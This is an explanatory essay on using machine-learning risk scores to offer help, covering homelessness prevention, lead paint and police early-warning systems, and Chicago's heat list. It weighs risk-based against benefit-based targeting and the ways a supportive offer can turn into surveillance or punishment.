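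The model rarely identifies people who are about to become homeless for the first time, though they make up about half of those who become homeless. Among people who became homeless, it identified 55% of those with a history of homelessness but only 4% of those without one. In one group the researchers examined, more than 80% of the tenants who got rental assistance under the existing process had never been homeless. If the county relied on the model alone, it would take help away from tenants like these, including some who were about to lose their homes for the first time.

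The researchers then tested the model in "shadow mode", running it alongside normal practice without letting it affect who got money. In September 2022, it produced a list of 100 tenants. By August 2023, 22 of them had used homelessness services, and 17 of those 22 had neither asked for nor received rental assistance. The model worked about as well on new data as it had on old records.

This doesn't show that the money would have kept those 17 people housed. Vajiac and colleagues cite an earlier Chicago study in which people who called for help when funds were available were 76% less likely to become homeless within six months than people who called when there were none. But those people had sought help themselves. The tenants the model ranks highest are far more likely than others to have been homeless or to have had a mental health crisis, and paying their overdue rent may not be enough.

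In 2024 the researchers were discussing a randomised trial with the county. The main difficulty was that a trial could mean refusing money to eligible tenants who would otherwise have got it. One alternative was a comparison group of people who happened to call when funds had run out. It is unclear whether the trial went ahead, or whether the county now uses the model to allocate money.

### Lead paint and police officers

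In the same Subsurface talk, Ghani described two projects where waiting for something to go wrong is especially harmful. One was in Chicago, where the health department used to inspect a home for lead paint only after a child's blood test showed poisoning, when the damage was already irreversible. Ghani's group used ten years of blood tests and home inspections, along with property records, to estimate a baby's risk at two or three months old, before the child could crawl and pick up lead dust. The department could then inspect the home and fix it in time. Ghani said a randomised trial found that the system was effective at finding hazards early, but he gave no figures and didn't say whether fewer children were poisoned.

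The police project began in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina. The department had an "early intervention system", software meant to warn supervisors when an officer was at risk of an incident such as an unjustified shooting, but nobody had evaluated it. Ghani said his group found that it flagged about half the officers and was little better than chance. Supervisors can't give special attention to half a department, so they had little reason to take a warning seriously.

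The replacement used personnel files, arrests, dispatch records, complaints and internal investigations to predict which officers were at risk over the next six to twelve months. The group found that officers were at higher risk for a while after responding to repeated calls about suicide attempts or domestic abuse involving children. One simple response is to send a different officer to the next such call. Others include training, counselling and time off duty. Ghani said a few departments were using the system, but he didn't report whether misconduct fell.

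Whether taking an officer off duty is help or discipline depends largely on what the officer loses. A few days' paid rest after a traumatic call is help. If the officer loses overtime or a chance at promotion, or gets a mark on their record, the department is punishing them for something they haven't done. Ghani objects to something similar when the police arrest someone because of a score. He didn't say whether officers kept their pay or could challenge a warning.

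The Fairness Tree doesn't handle this case easily, whether time off counts as help or as punishment. When the system misses a dangerous officer, the person most likely to suffer is a member of the public, who has no risk score and isn't in any of the groups being compared. A department could avoid some of the difficulty by using the scores only for mild responses, such as training and changes to dispatch, and by disciplining officers only for what they have done.

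## Objections to supportive prediction, and the replies

Objections to supportive prediction concern how a county chooses whom to help, what else officials do with a person's score, and whether that person would see the offer as help. Few people object to the county making the offer.

### Is risk the right thing to predict?

Ghani's projects mostly use risk-based targeting, which gives help first to the people with the highest risk scores. The alternative is benefit-based targeting, which gives help first to the people whose outcomes it is likely to improve most.

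In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) argue that the debate over racial bias in courtroom risk scores has distracted people from asking what the scores are for. In the 1920s, clinicians assessed offenders in order to choose a treatment. From the 1970s, statistical tools took over. They relied on facts such as age and criminal record, which predict well but can't be changed. A judge may decide not to release a man because of such a score, but can learn little from it about what would make him safer to release. Later tools added factors that can change, such as unemployment and drug use. But their designers still chose these factors by correlation, and a correlation doesn't show that finding the man a job would keep him from reoffending.

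Jail can also make people more likely to reoffend, because they lose jobs and family ties, so a score that leads to jail may help cause the reoffending it predicts. Barabas and colleagues propose using machine learning to look for possible causes of crime, and then causal methods to find out which are worth acting on.

Some of this doesn't apply to Ghani's work. Johnson County had already chosen the help it would offer, so the model only had to identify people to offer it to, not explain why they kept going back to jail. But the help also had to work for those people, and a risk score doesn't measure whether it would.

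In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. They call such systems "presumptively illegitimate" and want developers to bear the burden of justifying them. One of their seven objections is that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. A forecast of rain is enough for you to decide to take an umbrella, because you already know what an umbrella does. Wang and colleagues looked for policy problems this simple and found none.

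Their opening example is an imaginary state that refuses driving licences to teenagers with high risk scores. Some of the harms they describe, such as the stigma of failing and the lack of a useful appeal, matter less when the score leads to an offer that people can turn down. But the objection about interventions applies equally to help and to punishment.

Suppose a city can pay the overdue rent of 100 tenants and has two groups of 100 to choose from.

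| | Long history of homelessness | Recently lost a job |
|---|---|---|
| Become homeless without help | 60 | 20 |
| Become homeless with rent paid | 57 | 8 |
| Cases prevented | 3 | 12 |

The tenants in the first group mostly need something other than rent, such as psychiatric care. Risk-based targeting would pick them anyway, and would prevent three cases of homelessness instead of twelve. Yet its precision, the measure that Ghani and his colleagues used to compare models in Allegheny County, would be 60%, compared with 20% for the list that prevents twelve.

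If r₀ is a person's risk without help and r₁ is their risk with it, the benefit of helping them is r₀ − r₁. A risk score estimates only r₀, but it is still some guide to benefit, because r₁ can't fall below zero, so the benefit can't exceed r₀. For example, if someone has a 2% risk of homelessness without help, help can lower that risk by at most two percentage points.

In Allegheny County, the best models found ten times as many future cases of homelessness as picking tenants at random. Helping the people on the models' list would therefore prevent more cases than giving perfect help to tenants picked at random, as long as the help worked for more than one in ten of those who would otherwise become homeless. This is a good reply for Ghani's side when the outcome is rare, although it is drawn from his group's results and he has not made the argument himself.

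### What past trials show

In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) reanalysed five randomised trials to see who had gained most. The trials tested grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, small classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. For each trial, they estimated how badly people would have fared without the treatment.

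In most of the trials, the people at highest risk seemed to gain more on average, but there was no such pattern in the job training trial, and the estimates were very uncertain in all of them. Risk-based targeting tended to do better than picking people at random, but the margins of error overlapped in all five trials. Wilder, who like Ghani works at Carnegie Mellon, summed this up in a talk at a Max Planck institute by calling risk predictions "at best a noisy proxy" for the effect of treatment.

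When the researchers tried benefit-based targeting with the data they had, it clearly beat risk-based targeting only in the trial of small classes. The other trials had too few people, or recorded too little about each one, for a model to learn who would benefit.

Sharma and Wilder then simulated a much better model by giving it partial information about what later happened to each person. With this model, benefit-based targeting did better than risk-based targeting in every trial, and usually still did better after they deliberately biased the data. Wherever it worked, a policymaker would typically have to care at least 4.5 times as much about a fairly high-risk person as about a fairly low-risk one before preferring to target by risk. This shows how much benefit-based targeting might gain, but no agency could build that model. Using people's actual outcomes to help rank them probably also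 makes the method look better than it is, since some of those who seemed to benefit were just lucky.

A larger experiment found that risk-based targeting can do harm. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied more than 53,000 students at the City University of New York, some of whom got texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied on time by 6.4 percentage points in 2017 and 12.1 in 2018. Students with a middling likelihood of applying responded best, and targeting those least likely to apply did very poorly. Reminding only the half of students chosen by the researchers' preferred method would have achieved about 75% of the 2017 gain.

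In the model that fitted these results well, a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same amount. If that amount is 1.3, a student with a 50% chance of applying moves to about 57%, while one with a 5% chance moves only to about 6%. A text message can persuade a student who was already close to applying, but it can't do much for one who has dropped out.

This is worrying for Ghani because phone outreach is also a light form of help, although the weak evidence from Johnson County leaned the other way.

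Liu, Raji and 33 other researchers say in a July 2025 working paper, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, that predicting risk is enough when the help works so well that differences between people hardly matter. A large cash payment to somebody about to lose their home might be an example. Predicting risk was not enough in an American programme that required unemployed people to take training if a model predicted they would be out of work for a long time. An earlier study had found that the predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the training helped.

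Wilder is one of the 35, so the paper isn't independent support for his results. All four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization* also signed this paper, which is noticeably milder. Liu and colleagues accept that benefit is much harder to estimate than risk, and that there can be strong moral reasons to put the people in most danger first. They ask agencies to state those reasons openly instead of assuming that the people at highest risk are also the ones who would benefit most from help.

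Estimating benefit doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the estimate. Liu and colleagues describe a large trial in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested the most effective job programme for each client.

Part of this dispute is about values, so more data won't end it. Someone who agrees with Ghani that help should go where the need is greatest could still choose the first group in the table, but they would have to value preventing one case there at least as much as preventing four in the other group.

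Settling the factual part requires trials that offer the same help to people at every level of risk and are large enough to compare those levels. Johnson County's trial had the right design but too few people. Wilder has worked on a compromise in which an agency gives most places to people at high risk and assigns some at random, so that it can learn who benefits. Using data from human services in Pittsburgh, he found that this reduced immediate performance only modestly.

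There is also a practical reason to start such research with risk scores. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, calculate that testing a programme that halves the risk of being shot would take 680 people from the riskiest 1% in their data, or 1,092 from the next 1%. Because shootings are so rare, researchers have to find the people at high risk before they can learn which of them benefit.

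### Does help stay help?

Chicago's police department began using models in 2012 to predict who would shoot somebody or be shot, and received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop them. The best-known product was the Strategic Subject List, which newspapers called the heat list. To estimate a person's risk of being murdered, its first version counted how often they had been arrested with somebody who was later killed, or with an associate of such a person. In March 2013 the department sent its district commanders 426 names, in theory those of potential victims.

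That summer a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with one misdemeanour conviction, whose best friend had been killed the year before. According to *Chicago Police Using 'Heat List' to Prevent Violence* (2013), she was cordial but told him that he could be killed too, and that he would face the consequences if he committed any more crimes. Police1, a news site for police officers, reported that the strategy was to threaten people on the list with the full force of the law for even petty offences, while offering them help with finding work or social services. Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*, which draws on reporting by The Verge, blames the list for later violence against McDaniel. Although this is only one case, it shows that a visit from the police can itself be dangerous.

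Most people on the first list don't seem to have had any such offer. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in *Predictions put into practice*, and found that commanders had almost no guidance on what to do with the names. Only one of the 22 districts sent someone with the police who could arrange services. In most districts, officers just made more contact with the people listed. At meetings where commanders reported to their superiors, more than two thirds of presentations never mentioned the list. Senior officers gave little advice about it, and some of that advice was to find ways to detain people on the list for longer.

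People on the list were no less likely to be shot or murdered over the following year than similar people who weren't on it, but they were 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That figure is based on only nine arrests, against five in the matched comparison group, and it doesn't show that the list made anyone more violent. The model was built to find likely victims, but officers told the researchers that within a year they were looking through the list for suspects after shootings.

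Saunders and colleagues wrote that false positives are less of a problem if the response is benign and cheap, but can become a huge problem if it is invasive. Ghani later told Congress much the same thing.

The programme became more helpful in some ways. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot* describes later visits in which social workers accompanied the police and offered drug treatment, housing and job training. By then, the police and social workers had visited more than 1,300 people.

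But the list was also growing and being used more widely. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that 399,412 people had a score by July 2018, because the department scored everybody arrested in the previous four years. Somebody arrested once for speeding could have a score, while a gunshot victim with no arrests had none. Every officer could look up the scores, and from 2015 officers wrote them into arrest reports. The department sometimes sent them to prosecutors too, although senior staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had access. One district commander guessed that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data identified 16% as confirmed members.

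Several senior officers believed the scores existed only to refer people to the visits, but the department's written orders also allowed commanders to use the scores to choose repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. Anyone who received a visit might also face harsher charges if police arrested them again. The department ended the scores in November 2019 but kept the visits, and the Chicago Office of Inspector General warned that people referred in other ways might still face harsher charges.

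### Keeping a score away from the police

Heller and colleagues used the same police department's records differently. Their model predicts which of almost 644,000 people will be shot in the next 18 months. It doesn't try to predict who will shoot, because the records show only whom the police arrested for a shooting, and that depends partly on whom officers chose to investigate. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, almost 17% were shot, 106 times the rate for the city as a whole.

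The model's average predictions were accurate for each race, age group and sex, but it could not score people who had no recent contact with the police. It could score 78% of the Black men who were later shot, compared with half or fewer of the victims in other groups.

Heller and colleagues estimate that a programme that halved the risk for those 500 people would be worth up to $190,900 per person, because it would prevent about eight shootings for every 100 people, each with a social cost of about $2.3 million. But they argue against using the scores for policing. Even on this list, most people won't be shot. A social programme that takes on the wrong person wastes a place, whereas police attention may restrict that person's liberty. The study also doesn't show that likely victims are likely offenders.

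A closely related model helped to choose men for READI Chicago, a programme that offers an 18-month job together with therapy. Researchers gave community organisations publicly available information about the men but told the police nothing, and the organisations invited the men to join. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of the programme with 2,456 men, in which 55% of those offered a place started it. Outreach workers had referred some of the men, and the model had picked others. Serious violence fell mainly among men whom outreach workers had referred and the model also scored as high-risk. This suggests that a risk score can be more useful for checking a person's judgement than for replacing it.

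Comparing the two Chicago projects supports Ghani's claim that the action matters more than the prediction. It also shows that good intentions offer weak protection. Ghani proposes that agencies write down what a system is for, but that wouldn't have been enough in Chicago, where the written purposes included prosecution. Such a rule would have helped only if it had prohibited using the system for enforcement.

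The Chicago Office of Inspector General also recommended that the department say what people may use the scores for, give access only to staff who need it, list every outside agency that can see the scores, and monitor how those agencies use them. These rules would have stopped much of what went wrong, but they depend on the police to restrain themselves. READI's arrangement is stronger because an officer can't look up a score that the department doesn't have. Johnson County's crisis team could also keep its monthly lists out of police and court systems and log who opens them. A log would help settle the dispute, since an outside auditor could count how often somebody used a score for anything other than offering help.

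### Can anyone draw the line?

Keeping the police out doesn't protect people if the agency offering help can also punish them. Child welfare agencies are the clearest case. In Allegheny County, where Ghani's colleagues worked on rental assistance, child welfare staff use a screening tool when deciding which families to investigate. A separate programme uses scores to offer services to new parents.

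Suppose the county receives reports about 1,000 families, and a child is in real danger in 50 of them. The tool flags 200 families, including 40 of those 50. If the county investigates all 200, it puts 160 families through an inquiry they didn't need and misses ten of the children in danger. If it offers all 200 a visit from a family support worker instead, the 160 can decline. This is Ghani's argument, and it is sound so far.

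But the 40 can also say no. A man in Chicago who turns down a job programme is mostly risking his own life, whereas a parent who turns down a family support worker puts the child at risk. An agency that believes its scores will find it hard to accept the parent's refusal, and if officials respond with an investigation, the offer was never really voluntary. The worker who visits may also have a legal duty to report suspected abuse, so accepting help carries some risk even for a family that welcomes it.

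The table from Ghani's workshop would quickly show this disagreement, because the worst outcome for the child is being missed and the worst outcome for the parent is a needless investigation. But it doesn't settle whose view should count.

The same difficulty arises in the courts, where a programme's name doesn't show whether it helps people. Liu and colleagues point out that "supervised release", which lets people go home before trial under certain conditions, means electronic monitoring in Cook County, Illinois, but meant counsellors and social services in a pilot in Queens, New York. Whether an action helps can also depend on what would have happened without it. Even an ankle monitor is a kind of help to somebody who would otherwise be in jail, but it punishes somebody the judge would have released anyway, and gives them new rules to break.

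An agency can test whether its use of a prediction is supportive by asking whether people can refuse without anyone holding it against them, and whether the staff who make the offer pass on what they see. A decision to investigate fails the first test because a family can't opt out. An offer to new parents could pass both if investigators never saw the scores or the refusals, and staff passed on only what the law requires them to report.

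An agency could also check the results by offering services to some high-scoring families at random and comparing how often they and the other high-scoring families were later investigated. If the families offered services were investigated more often, with no sign that their children had been in more danger, that would suggest the offer had worked as surveillance. The agency would also do well to ask families why they refused, because those families are the most likely to have seen the offer as a threat.
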